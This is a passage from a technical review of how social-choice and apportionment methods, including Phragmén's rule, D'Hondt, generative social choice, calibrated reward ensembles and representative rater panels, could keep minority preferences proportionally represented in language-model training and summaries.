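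Sarwar and colleagues' alternative selects the most relevant documents while requiring that every topic appear at least once and get at least roughly its share of the places. Finding the best whole-number solution is too slow in general, so they allow fractions of documents and then use a lottery to round them to whole ones. When software discovered the topics itself, the method covered more topics than PM-2 and scored 5.5% higher on a standard measure of variety. The proportions hold only on average, though, and a particular list can still miss a topic.

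### One rule across many prompts

PM-2 deals with one list, while Peters looks at a long series of decisions on different questions, where a group that loses one decision can win a later one. He proposes a voting rule that the Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén published in 1894.

In each round, every voter marks the options they approve of, and the rule picks one. Each decision creates one unit of *load*, which the rule spreads over the voters who approved of the winning option. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest load among its supporters as low as possible. Voters who have won many rounds carry a lot of load, so the rule is less likely to pick the options they approve of.

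In Peters's emoji example, with six raters against emojis and four in favour, the rule works like this:

| Prompt | Load per supporter if "no emojis" wins | Load per supporter if "emojis" wins | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | no emojis |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | emojis |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | no emojis |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie, broken here for no emojis |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | emojis |

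Two of the five decisions favour emojis, exactly the minority's share, and the pattern then repeats. The rule also guarantees that if 30% of the voters all approve of at least one of the same options in every round, they get a decision they approve of in at least 30% of the rounds, rounded down.

In preference training, each prompt would be a round and the raters would be the voters. But each rater sees only a few prompts, so the rule would have little information about how often most raters had won or lost. One could predict the missing judgments, but the guarantee would then apply to the predictions rather than to the raters' actual judgments.

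Peters's second proposal merges several language models into one. For each new token, every model would approve all the tokens it gives a high enough probability, and Phragmén's rule would determine the winner. Someone drafting a document for a committee could set up one model per member, instructed to include that member's views. A user could also weight the models, for example to control how often an assistant searches the web or draws a picture.

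He is frank about the obstacles:

- A minority model can lose control in the middle of a sentence. If it has 5% of the weight, it might pick about one token in twenty, and scattered words don't make a point of view.
- Voting on whole sentences avoids this, but two models will rarely propose the same sentence, so the rule can't see where they agree.
- Each model reads the text written so far. A model with instructions to use emojis may see hundreds of words without any and stop proposing them, since consistency now counts against it.
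- Running n models costs at least n times as much as running one.
- The rule takes approvals, whereas models produce probabilities.

The third problem is the hardest to fix by choosing a better voting rule, because earlier decisions change later votes. After losing ten rounds, a model may stop voting for emojis, whereas a rater who likes them would still like them. The voting rule then can't represent the model's earlier preference, because no vote expresses it.

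There is some evidence for the third application, though Peters calls it preliminary. The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people judged what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. Earlier researchers had trained a separate preference model on each participant's answers and let the models vote on new cases with a rule similar to Borda. Peters and his coauthors repeated this with proportional rules. The Borda-style vote made majoritarian choices, while the proportional rules produced decisions that took several perspectives into account. Training a single preference model on everyone's combined answers also made the decisions more majoritarian, as one would expect from the way RLHF pools its raters.

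### The D'Hondt bias inside the new rules

Phragmén's rule works well for the emoji example because 40% is a large minority and 40% of five rounds is a whole number. It does much worse in the running example. If each of the 1,000 people approves only of their favourite answer and the system replies ten times, all ten replies go to A.

Brill and colleagues explain why by studying rules based on approvals when each voter approves all of one party's candidates and no others. Every such rule then becomes an apportionment method, and Phragmén's rule becomes D'Hondt. The load on each of A's supporters after s replies is s/824, and B's first reply would put a load of 1/47 on each of its supporters. Choosing the smaller load is the same as choosing the larger D'Hondt quotient.

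*Proportional approval voting*, another widely studied rule from the 1890s, has the same bias. Each person contributes one point for the first chosen output they approve of, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on, and the rule picks the set with the most points. A tenth A reply adds 82.4 points (824/10), more than the 47 points a first B reply adds.

Both rules meet their guarantees here. In this setting the guarantees amount to lower quota, which entitles A to at least eight replies and everyone else to none. Giving A ten replies satisfies that. So a developer could adopt a rule with a proven proportionality guarantee, check that the guarantee holds, and still get the same list as from winner-take-all.

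Brill and colleagues also identify rules that become less biased methods. The last column applies each one to the running example.

| Rule | How it chooses | Becomes | Ten replies (A, B, C, D, E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | most approvals | winner-take-all | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Proportional approval voting | points of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | D'Hondt | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Phragmén's rule | lowest maximum load | D'Hondt | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
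| Approval voting with odd divisors | points of 1, 1/3, 1/5, … | Sainte-Laguë | 9, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Phragmén's variance rule | lowest sum of squared loads | Sainte-Laguë | 9, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Monroe's rule | each output represents equally many people | largest remainder | 8, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Approval voting with square divisors | points of 1, 1/4, 1/9, … | a divisor method that favours small groups | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

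Monroe's rule assigns exactly 100 of the 1,000 people to each reply and chooses the replies so that as many people as possible get one they approve of. With ten A replies, 824 people do. With nine As and one B, 871 do, and with eight As, one B and one C, 892 do, which is the most possible.

A system that makes its decisions one by one can change from D'Hondt to Sainte-Laguë simply by giving each person's vote a weight of 1/(2s + 1) instead of 1/(s + 1), where s is the number of past decisions they approved of. But it would lose the guarantee of respecting lower quota, which Brill and colleagues prove that proportional approval voting alone provides among rules of its type. With Sainte-Laguë's weights, a 59% majority facing six small groups could get four replies out of ten.

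A's surplus under D'Hondt never exceeds a few replies, so the bias matters less in a longer series. It is negligible for a training set with thousands of prompts, as long as the system keeps its records from beginning to end. It matters for a list of ten, or for a system that deletes its records after every conversation.

Approval ballots give small groups an advantage that party votes don't. Suppose the supporters of B, C, D and E would all accept a compromise, F, as well as their own favourites. F then has 176 supporters, and under Phragmén's rule it takes fifth place, ahead of A's fifth reply. The four groups get one reply instead of none, and nobody had to decide beforehand that they belonged together. D'Hondt's bias remains, since the 17.6% get one reply out of ten rather than the two they would get under Sainte-Laguë.

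### Statements that each stand for the same number of people

Such a compromise is useful only if someone thinks of it. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) have a language model write it. They aim to summarize what many people think about an issue in k statements, each representing an equal share of the population (a fifth each if there are five statements).

The list is meant to satisfy *balanced justified representation*. This requires a way to assign each of the n people to one of the k statements, with about n/k people per statement, so that no group of at least n/k people has a common complaint. A group has such a complaint if all its members would rate some other statement at or above a certain level, but each rates their own assigned statement below that level.

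The balanced condition closes a loophole in the older, unbalanced one, which lets one statement satisfy any number of people. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) gives the example of a list of seven opinions in which two very popular ones may be enough to meet the unbalanced condition, so the other five could be anything. Under the balanced condition, a popular statement uses up its fifth or seventh of the people, and the next statement has to serve others.

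Fish and colleagues' procedure builds the list one statement at a time. It looks for a statement and a group of n/k people such that the least satisfied person in the group is as satisfied as possible. It adds the statement, removes the group and repeats with whoever is left. A language model predicts how a person would rate a new statement, based on what they wrote in a survey, and writes statements that suit a given group. If the model did both perfectly, the list would always meet the condition.

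To test this, they surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and had GPT-4o produce five statements. Three were clearly in favour of abortion rights, one was against, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible.

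| | Fish and colleagues' procedure | GPT-4o asked directly for five statements |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group found with a common complaint | 5 | 9 |

Both lists did well, and the procedure's advantage is small. Neither list came close to breaking the condition in these tests, since a group would need 20 members to break it. But the researchers could check each list only against the statements on the other, so they don't claim to have proved that either meets the condition.

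In the running example, the condition protects small groups no better than lower quota does. Ten statements for 1,000 people means 100 people per statement, and B has only 47. If the four small groups have nothing in common, even ten statements in favour of A would satisfy the condition. The procedure protects small groups better than the condition requires. After eight statements for A, it has removed 800 people, and 176 of the 200 who remain belong to the small groups, so the last two statements have to suit mostly those groups. Fish and colleagues describe the procedure as a variant of a step-by-step version of Monroe's rule, which explains why it treats leftovers much as largest remainder does.

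### Sharing out words instead of items

With five statements, each group's share of the list must still be a multiple of one fifth. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a successor with the same main title, limits the total number of words and lets the number and length of statements vary. Each group controls a share of the words equal to its share of the people.

They illustrate the reason with an example in which nine of ten people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite. A summary that gives each opinion one short statement of the same length covers everyone, but a reader could easily think opinion was evenly split. Under the new condition, statements of the majority's opinion would take up nine tenths of the words.

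Words are much finer units than statements, so rounding hardly matters. For a summary of 160 words, the quotas in the running example are 131.8, 7.5, 7.2, 6.9 and 6.6 words. But seven words are too few to say much, and using 132 words on A is wasteful if 40 would explain it. Printing "82%" next to a short statement would correct the false impression in fewer words.

The 2025 paper's other improvement is a guarantee that allows for the language model's mistakes, weakening gradually as they grow. For example, if the model misses the best statement and finds one with only half as many supporters, a group may have to be twice as large to be protected. A minority just above the original threshold can therefore lose its protection altogether.

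Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, collected through the discussion platform Polis. They rated from 1 to 6 how well the summary represented each person. They also tested other possible statements and counted how many revealed a group with a justified complaint.

| Dataset | Average rating, PROSE | Average rating, GPT-4o asked directly | Statements exposing a complaint, PROSE | Statements exposing a complaint, GPT-4o asked directly |
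|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, ratings evenly spread | 3.42 | 2.76 | 19% | 65% |
| Birth control reviews, mostly extreme ratings | 3.87 | 3.10 | 14% | 36% |
| Obesity drug reviews | 3.39 | 2.75 | 10% | 39% |
| Bowling Green suggestions | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

The improvement is larger than in the abortion study, but no people rated these summaries. GPT-4o predicted the ratings, using a different and more expensive prompt from the one inside PROSE. The two sets of predictions agreed only loosely, which makes it less likely that PROSE's summaries were simply tuned to score well on its own predictions, but also leaves some doubt about how accurately either set predicts what people think.

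### Checking a finished list

All these procedures control how a system builds its list. Someone outside the company usually sees only the result. Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters (2026), in *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, offer a way to audit a list without knowing where it came from. (This is Jannik Peters, not Dominik.)

The audit gives every item on the list a price of one unit and works out how the people who approve of it could have paid for it. The money a person must have had measures their influence. For ten items and 75 people, equal influence would mean a budget of 10/75, or 0.13, each. The budgets must also explain why other items are missing from the list, so the people who wanted a missing item may not have enough unspent money between them to buy it.

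The researchers tried this on 75 of the Bowling Green comments. They sorted the comments into six topics and used an older, purely statistical method to pick ten of them as a summary. The table shows the three topics with the clearest errors.

| Topic | Share of comments | Quota for ten places | Places in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and transit | 21% | 2.1 | 0 |
| Urban planning and environment | 16% | 1.6 | 5 |
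| Education and youth | 9% | 0.9 | 3 |

Nothing in the summary method kept the topics in proportion. Rounding doesn't explain the result, since any method that satisfies lower quota would give infrastructure at least two places. Majority bias doesn't explain it either, because the smallest of the three topics got more than three times its quota.

The audit found the problem without using the topic labels. It estimated approvals from the comments' wording, treating each commenter as approving of the comments most similar to their own. Under the researchers' main method, 40 of the 75 people had less than an equal share of influence. The average budget was 0.12 for people who wrote about infrastructure and 0.36 for those who wrote about education. Several people who wanted better internet and cable television also had low budgets, which pointed to a complaint that was not visible in the six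 topics.

However, an older way of setting the prices missed the problem because it gave nearly everyone a similar budget for the same summary. Many sets of prices can explain one list, so a company that wanted to look fair could choose a flattering set. The estimated approvals are also a weak point, and Boehmer and colleagues report some odd estimates.

Their test doesn't show how language models summarize, because none wrote the summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) did study language models, and found that their summaries of public discussions tend to under-represent minority positions. Auditing these summaries with budgets would be harder, because a written summary isn't divided into separate items. Someone would first have to split it into claims and decide which people each claim represents.

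## Can training be changed so that minority shares survive?

Standard preference training fits one score to everyone's comparisons and then maximizes it, which can reduce a minority's share almost to nothing. Preference matching keeps the single score but changes the accompanying penalty. Other proposals change the method of turning comparisons into a policy, the number of reward models, or the choice of raters.

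### Proportional replies from comparisons

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* sets two requirements for any rule that turns people's rankings into a policy. One, *population-proportional alignment*, requires the policy to give each answer with a probability of at least α times the share of people who rank that answer first, where α is greater than zero. If α is 1, every group gets its full share. If α is 0.5, E, with 4.1% of people, gets at least 2.05% of the replies. Because α can be tiny and can vary with the population, the requirement by itself rules out little more than ignoring a group completely. Nash learning and reward maximization without a penalty both fail even this requirement.

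*Population-bounded manipulability* limits what a group can gain by lying. If a group has share w, the probability of its answer may not exceed γ₁w + γ₂, however its members misreport their preferences. The constants add up to 1 and γ₁ is positive, so only a group that includes everyone can be certain that the model will always give its answer.

Ordinary reward maximization also violates this second requirement. Suppose 30% of people rank three answers P, Q, R, 45% rank them Q, P, R, and 25% rank them R, P, Q. P has the highest Borda count, 65% against 60% for Q, so the model always answers P. If the 45% group falsely ranks P last, P's count falls to 42.5%, below Q's 60%, and the model always answers Q, the group's first choice.

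A rule called *random dictatorship* fully meets both requirements. It draws one person at random and gives that person's favourite answer, so each answer's probability equals the share of people who favour it. Nobody gains by lying, because only the top choice counts and misreporting it only helps another answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows, in its own model of people's preferences, that a developer can build such a lottery into a single set of model parameters. It also warns that the rule can act on a majority's weak preferences and do outsized harm to a minority.

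### What comparisons can't reveal

Random dictatorship needs to know each person's favourite, and comparisons of two replies at a time don't always reveal how many people favour each answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* gives two populations that would produce exactly the same data:

| Ranking | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Q, P, R | 1/3 | none |
| R, P, Q | 1/3 | none |
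| R, Q, P | none | 1/3 |

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer P to Q, two thirds prefer P to R, and two thirds prefer Q to R. Yet Q is due a third of the replies in the first population and none in the second. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the percentages are already exact. A developer could ask each annotator to pick a favourite from the whole set, but most preference datasets don't record favourites.

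The comparisons do set an upper limit on each share. Everyone who ranks Q first prefers it in every comparison, so Q's share can't be larger than its lowest win rate against any other answer. The limits here are 2/3 for P, 1/3 for Q and 1/3 for R. The paper's method gives each answer a probability proportional to its limit, so P gets 50% and Q and R get 25% each.

That is wrong for both populations, but never by much. The limits add up to 4/3, so dividing by that total leaves every group with at least three quarters of its share. In general, a group gets at least its share divided by the sum of the limits. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the data before deploying the model.

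The method can also err in favour of small groups. In the running example, the result depends on what the supporters of B, C, D and E think of A. The table shows the formula's results for two possibilities, assuming A's supporters don't share a ranking of the other four answers.

| Answer | Preference share | Replies if the small groups all rank A second | Replies if the small groups all rank A last |
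|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.4% | 84.4% | 53.9% |
| B | 4.7% | 4.2% | 11.5% |
| C | 4.5% | 4.0% | 11.5% |
| D | 4.3% | 3.8% | 11.5% |
| E | 4.1% | 3.6% | 11.5% |

In the last column, the 17.6% of people outside A's group all prefer B, C, D and E to A. The data can't show which of the four they like best, so the method allows for each one being the first choice of all 17.6%. A then gets little more than half the replies, although 82.4% of people rank it first. This is the opposite of majority bias, and A's supporters could reasonably object to it.

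With two answers, the limits add up to exactly 1 and the method reproduces the shares. With more answers, the guarantee weakens. The limits of any two answers add up to at most 1, because one answer's win rate against the other is the other's loss rate, so the limits of M answers add up to at most M/2. Every group therefore gets at least 2/M of its share, which is a fifth for ten answers. The paper proves that no method using only comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M in every case. For example, if every pair of ten answers is tied 50/50, the safest policy gives each answer 10%, although half the people may rank one of them first and the other half rank it last.

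A group can still gain a little by lying. Its best strategy is to name its true favourite and misreport the rest, and the paper proves that this can't raise its answer's share above (1 + w)/2. For E that general limit is 52%, which is too high to be reassuring. A tighter limit, based on E's lowest win rate, is 4.1% or 15.5% in the two cases in the table.

### Results on films, colours and writing styles

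The researchers first tested the method on film recommendations, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often a person would prefer the recommended film to a random one, and the fraction of its share that the worst-served group received.

| Method | Preferred to a random film | Fraction of its share that the worst-served group got |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | 77.8% | 0 |
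| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional method | 59.9% | 0.49 |

The films' limits averaged 0.189, so they added up to about 3.8, which guarantees each group only 26% of its share, though the worst-served group got nearly twice that.

The win rate is lower partly because no method can both always follow the majority and give the minority its share. The researchers therefore added a setting that gradually moves probability toward the answers with the highest limits. At the setting's maximum, the win rate rises to 77.8% and the worst-served group gets nothing.

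They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. One test used ten questions about favourite colours, ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated people. The other used a general set of prompts, with GPT-4.1 supplying the preferences of groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. The win rate here compares the fine-tuned model with the same model before this training.

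| Test | Win rate, proportional method | Win rate, DPO | Worst-served group's fraction, proportional method | Worst-served group's fraction, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The colour test is the cleanest, because the researchers could read the probabilities directly from the model. The worst-served group got only 9% of its share. For simulated rankings of the same kind with 20 answers, the formula guarantees about a third of that share on average, so most of the shortfall probably comes from training the language model rather than from the missing information. In the expertise test, the method barely differed from direct preference optimization. GPT-4.1 sorted the replies into groups in that test, and the researchers think its errors hid some of the effect. They describe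 the results as initial evidence and say measuring proportionality in language models remains an open problem.

### Why one score can't fit every disagreement

The proportional method uses win rates, which a reward model has to turn into one score per reply. Dong and colleagues show where this conversion fails and describe the problem as a tradeoff between representation and rationalizability. "Representation" here means the features a reward model uses to tell replies apart, not the representation of people.

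A reward model converts a reply into a list of numbers, called features, and computes a score from them. Two replies with the same features get the same score, even if people clearly prefer one. More detailed features fix this, but they can also reveal patterns of preference that no set of scores can match. Suppose P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each with two thirds of the votes. A two-thirds win rate requires a score gap of log 2, about 0.69. P would have to score 0.69 more than Q, Q 0.69 more than R, and R 0.69 more than P, which is impossible.

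Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error is exactly the sum of these two parts. They measured both on simulated data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies. As they added features, the first part fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Training the features and the scores together doesn't reliably find that number.

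Coarse features put a small group at risk because a reward model that can't distinguish B from A can't reward B separately, whatever B's supporters say. Detailed features remove that risk but not the conflict between groups. A reward model that fits people's preferences poorly can still produce the right shares. In the example with P, Q and R, the best single reward model scores all three equally, so with a neutral reference model each gets a third of the replies. Those shares are correct if a third of people rank them P-Q-R, a third Q-R-P, and a third R-P-Q.

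Three reward models, one for each of those rankings, would reproduce every comparison exactly. Each model is consistent, and the cycle appears only when they are combined.

### Several reward models with different weights

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea with a set of reward models whose weights add up to 1. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every prompt and every pair of replies, the models that prefer the first reply have a combined weight equal to the fraction of annotators who prefer it. The developer trains a separate policy on each reward model. The system can then pick a policy at random for each new reply, using the weights as probabilities.

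Because the weights can be fractions, five reward models can match the running example exactly, while a set of equally weighted models would need 1,000 members. The weights help only if the system uses them. Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing users a reply from every policy, which would ignore the weights and give A one place out of five.

Perfect calibration could require as many reward models as there are people, so the researchers allow an error ε, the average squared gap between the combined weight of the models that prefer a reply and the fraction of annotators who prefer it. They prove that about 1/(4ε) models are enough, however large the population. In the proof, they pick k annotators at random and give each one's reward function equal weight. If a fraction p of the population prefers a reply, the fraction among the k chosen annotators has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at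 most 1/(4k). The average error over all possible draws is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one draw must have an error no larger than that.

| Reward models | Error ε that is always achievable | Typical gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 16 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 5 |

These figures are less reassuring for a small group than for the population as a whole. If the set leaves out a 5% group that disagrees with everyone else on every comparison, each gap is five percentage points and the error is only 0.0025. A set with an error of 0.01 could therefore omit that group, or even one of nearly 10%. A random draw of 25 annotators has a 28% chance of including nobody from a 5% group.

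A calibrated set of reward models can also misrepresent people's first choices. For example, a set that gives a weight of 2/3 to a model ranking P, Q, R and 1/3 to one ranking R, Q, P is perfectly calibrated for both of the populations that produce the same comparisons. But a third of the first population ranks Q first, and neither model does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that fixing it would take richer data, such as full rankings or people's favourites from larger sets of options.

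Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is also hard. For one prompt with m replies, such a set always exists with at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 models (11 for five replies). But the researchers prove that finding one is *NP-hard*, meaning that no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every large case unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. An algorithm that could always find such a set could also tell whether a table of win rates can come from any population of consistent people, and could therefore solve the known hard problem of ordering items to violate as few given constraints as possible.

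### How well small sets of reward models work

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time. They train the first reward model to predict the fraction of annotators who preferred each reply, and each later model to correct the errors that remain. After each addition, they adjust all the weights. The method needs several judgments of the same comparison. Many datasets collect these but then reduce them to a single majority label.

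The researchers trained eight Llama-3-8B reward models on each of four datasets. Three contain human judgments, and the fourth uses scores from existing models instead. On new prompts, sets of two to four models already had a lower calibration error than any single reward model could achieve, and the gains from adding more models faded after about six.

That comparison favours the new method somewhat. The single model always sides with the majority, so it treats a 60/40 split as 100/0. A Bradley–Terry reward model can predict a 60% chance, and if it did so accurately, its error on that split would be zero. The baseline reasonably represents a policy that strongly maximizes one reward, but it understates what one reward model can express.

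The measurements are also noisy. One dataset averaged four judgments per comparison. If the population is evenly split, sampling four people at random would produce an error of 0.0625 on average, even for a perfect set. The researchers show that this noise adds the same expected amount to every set's score, so rankings between sets remain meaningful.

The researchers had each reward model rank 100 replies to each of 50 prompts to see whether the models differed. The rankings did differ, though least on the smallest dataset. But the researchers used these rankings in place of separately trained policies, so the experiments don't measure what share of replies a minority would get. The datasets also lacked annotator identities, so nobody could check whether any reward model matched a real group.

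### Removing outliers can remove a minority

A set of reward models could include one that reflects views almost everyone rejects. Halpern and colleagues therefore give each model a *disagreement score*, the chance that it disagrees with a random annotator about a random comparison. A model is an outlier if its score exceeds a chosen multiple of the lowest possible score, plus an allowance for the set's calibration error. They prove that outliers can have a weight of at most 1/(b − 1), where b is the chosen multiple, and that a developer can remove them without harming calibration much.

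Removing outliers this way can exclude the views of small groups. Suppose 95% of annotators agree on every comparison and 5% always disagree with them. The majority's reward model has a disagreement score of 5%, and the minority's has 95%. In a perfectly calibrated set with a multiple of 18, the cutoff is 90%, so the minority's model counts as an outlier. Removing it introduces an error of 0.0025, well within what the theorem allows. The score measures distance from everyone else, so it can't be used to distinguish harmful views from unpopular ones. A developer who wants to exclude harmful views needs a separate standard for harm.

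The guarantee is also weak unless calibration is very good. With an error of 0.01 and a multiple of 9, the allowance alone is 1. Disagreement scores cannot exceed 1, so nothing would count as an outlier.

### When every reward model has one vote

Some systems can't use weights. For example, a developer might want a jury of ten reward models, each with one vote on every reply. Halpern and colleagues' work on ranking compression covers this case by reducing n people's rankings to k rankings that count equally. Its three conditions all use the same ratio of people to rankings. For any whole number t up to k, a group of t × n/k people is entitled to t of the k rankings. With 1,000 people and ten rankings, that is one ranking per 100 people.

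- *Positional proportionality* applies when that many people rank an answer among their top two, for example. At least t of the k rankings must then place it in the top two, and likewise for any other position.
- *Proportionality for solid coalitions*, the condition introduced earlier, does the same for people who put the same set of answers on top, in any order.
- *Pairwise proportionality* applies when that many people prefer one answer to another. At least t of the rankings must do so.

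The first two conditions can each always be met, and a fast algorithm finds the rankings. For solid coalitions, the proof treats each person's ranking as a path. The path for P, Q, R goes from the empty set to {P}, then {P, Q}, then {P, Q, R}. Each person sends k/n of a unit along their path, so k units flow in total, and the flow through any set equals its supporters' quota. Rounding that quota down gives a whole-number minimum for each set. The fractional flow meets these minimums, so by a standard result about networks, some whole-number flow does too. That flow splits into k complete paths, which are the k rankings. These rankings needn't match any real person's, and the paper shows that requiring a match can make all three conditions impossible to meet.

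All three conditions guarantee only lower quota, so they guarantee no place to a group smaller than n/k. In the running example with k = 10, ten copies of an A supporter's ranking could satisfy the condition for solid coalitions, which is the same result as winner-take-all. B is guaranteed a place only if k is at least 22, and E only if k is at least 25. A developer could still use largest remainder to fill the places that the condition leaves open.

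Small groups with similar preferences can do better together. If all 176 supporters of B, C, D and E rank those four answers above A, they form a solid coalition with a quota of 1.76. At least one of the ten rankings must then put those four answers on top, though the condition doesn't determine which of them comes first. If the supporters all rank A second instead, they have no such guarantee.

Pairwise proportionality, by contrast, is sometimes impossible to satisfy. The paper proves that for every k of at least 2 and every n of at least k + 2, some set of n rankings cannot be reduced to k rankings that satisfy it. The smallest case reduces four rankings to two. If all four people prefer one answer to another, both output rankings must agree. If only two or three people do, at least one output ranking must agree. The proof links 24 answers in four cycles of these requirements. Any ranking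 that respects the unanimous preferences fails every non-unanimous requirement in at least one cycle. The other ranking would then have to meet all the requirements in that cycle, which would place an answer above itself.

Such cases may be rare. A computer search found that four rankings of up to seven answers can always be reduced to two. The problem also disappears if opinion has a simple structure. k rankings can meet all three conditions at once if the answers lie on a line, such as from left to right, and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. They can also meet the pairwise and coalition conditions if the people can be put in an order where, for any two answers, everyone who prefers one comes before everyone who prefers the other.

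This impossibility doesn't contradict the result on pairwise calibration. Calibration allows an average error, so small gaps on some pairs can offset a large gap on another, while pairwise proportionality sets a minimum for every pair. Relaxing that minimum doesn't always help. If the number of people needed for each ranking is doubled, the developer can satisfy the condition without considering anyone's preferences, by using any ranking for half the places, rounded up, and its reverse for the rest.

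### Changing who the raters are

None of these methods can represent people whose preferences aren't in the data. To address this, Sana and colleagues drew their panel of 145 raters by lottery from a pool of 1,394. The lottery could only select panels that matched the US population closely enough. Of all such lotteries, they used the one that maximized the lowest chance of selection any person had, then the second lowest, and so on.

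The researchers tried two versions of panel training. A *hard panel* trains only on the comparisons made by the panel's 145 members, about a tenth of the total. A *soft panel* keeps everyone's comparisons and weights each person by their chance of being on a panel. The researchers prove that the soft panel's training objective equals the hard panel's objective averaged over all possible draws.

They trained Llama models with direct preference optimization and had GPT-5.2 rank the replies to 3,000 questions. The standard was a set of 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. These are the results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

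| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Soft panel against all raters, unweighted | 52.0% | 50.6% to 53.4% |
| Hard panel against all raters, unweighted | 61.8% | 60.2% to 63.4% |
| Hard panel against the dataset's own US sample | 57.6% | 56.1% to 59.2% |

The difference between the two panels is puzzling. If representativeness fully explained it, the soft panel should do about as well as an average hard panel, yet its advantage is tiny. The researchers drew only one hard panel, which may have been unusually good by chance. They also trained every model for the same number of steps, so the hard panel's model saw each of its comparisons about ten times as often. Training it for fewer steps left the order unchanged and narrowed the gaps only slightly, which suggests the repetition isn't the main cause. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, so matching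 American demographics didn't make the panel equally representative of American residents.

A representative panel also does not change the later steps. Suppose 40% of the population prefers No, but only 30% of a convenience sample does. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, the value in these experiments, correcting the 30% to 40% raises No's share of replies under the idealized formula from 0.02% to 1.7%. That is still less than a twentieth of its 40% share in the population. A representative panel would help most where the convenience sample had the wrong majority.

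A developer who knows which group each judgment comes from can also adjust the groups' influence during training. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) gives more weight to groups whose past reward scores have been low. On survey questions, this raised the score of the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with averaging the groups' rewards. But the method is designed to make groups equally satisfied, and its formula doesn't include their sizes. A group with 5% of the population can therefore have as much influence as one with 80%, or more if the model has been serving it badly.

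### What a group of 5% can count on

The methods guarantee different things, so their guarantees are hard to compare. The table shows what each method guarantees for a group that makes up 5% of the population and has its own favourite answer.

| Method | What the group is promised | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing one reward | nothing | – |
| Population-proportional policy | 5% of replies with two answers, at least 1% with ten | exact win rates and perfect training |
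| Pairwise calibration | some weight in the set of reward models | error below 0.0025, and the group disagrees with everyone else on every comparison |
| Ranking compression | one ranking out of 20, but none out of 19 or fewer | everyone in the group ranks the same answer first |
| Representative panel | seven of 145 raters | the group is a demographic category with a quota |
| Adaptive group weights | more influence when its past scores are low | the developer has labelled the group |

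Only the population-proportional policy guarantees a minority group a share of the replies themselves. The other guarantees cover the reward models or the raters, so a developer could meet them and still lose the minority's answer in the final training step. The guarantee about replies has so far held better in theory than in a language model. In the colour test, the worst-served group received 9% of its share. At that rate, a group making up 5% of the population would get about one reply in 230.

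## Which groups should count, and when is a proportional share the right aim?

Every method and guarantee so far starts from a list of groups that someone has already chosen. The running example splits the 176 people who prefer something other than A into four groups, but another analyst might count them as one.

The next table shows how many of the ten replies each method gives to the same 176 people when they are divided in four different ways. A's 824 supporters stay together, and the combined quota of the 176 people is always 1.76.

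| Method | One group of 176 | Three groups of about 59 | The original four groups | Nine groups of about 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D'Hondt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest remainder | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Adams | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Under D'Hondt, a single group of 176 beats A's tenth quotient of 82.4, but none of the smaller groups does. Adams gives every group one reply before any group gets a second, so nine tiny groups take nine of the ten replies. Under Sainte-Laguë, the result depends on group size, because a group of 59 is just large enough to beat A's eighth quotient of 54.9 and a group of 47 isn't. Largest remainder never gives the 176 people more than two replies, because A always keeps its lower quota of eight.

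The majority can gain from splitting too. If A were split into ten versions with about 82 supporters each, those versions would get all ten replies under both Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder. Under winner-take-all, however, splitting can leave the majority with no replies. If A's supporters were spread evenly over 18 versions, no version would have more than 46, and B, with 47, would get every reply.

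### Methods that reward mergers and methods that reward splits

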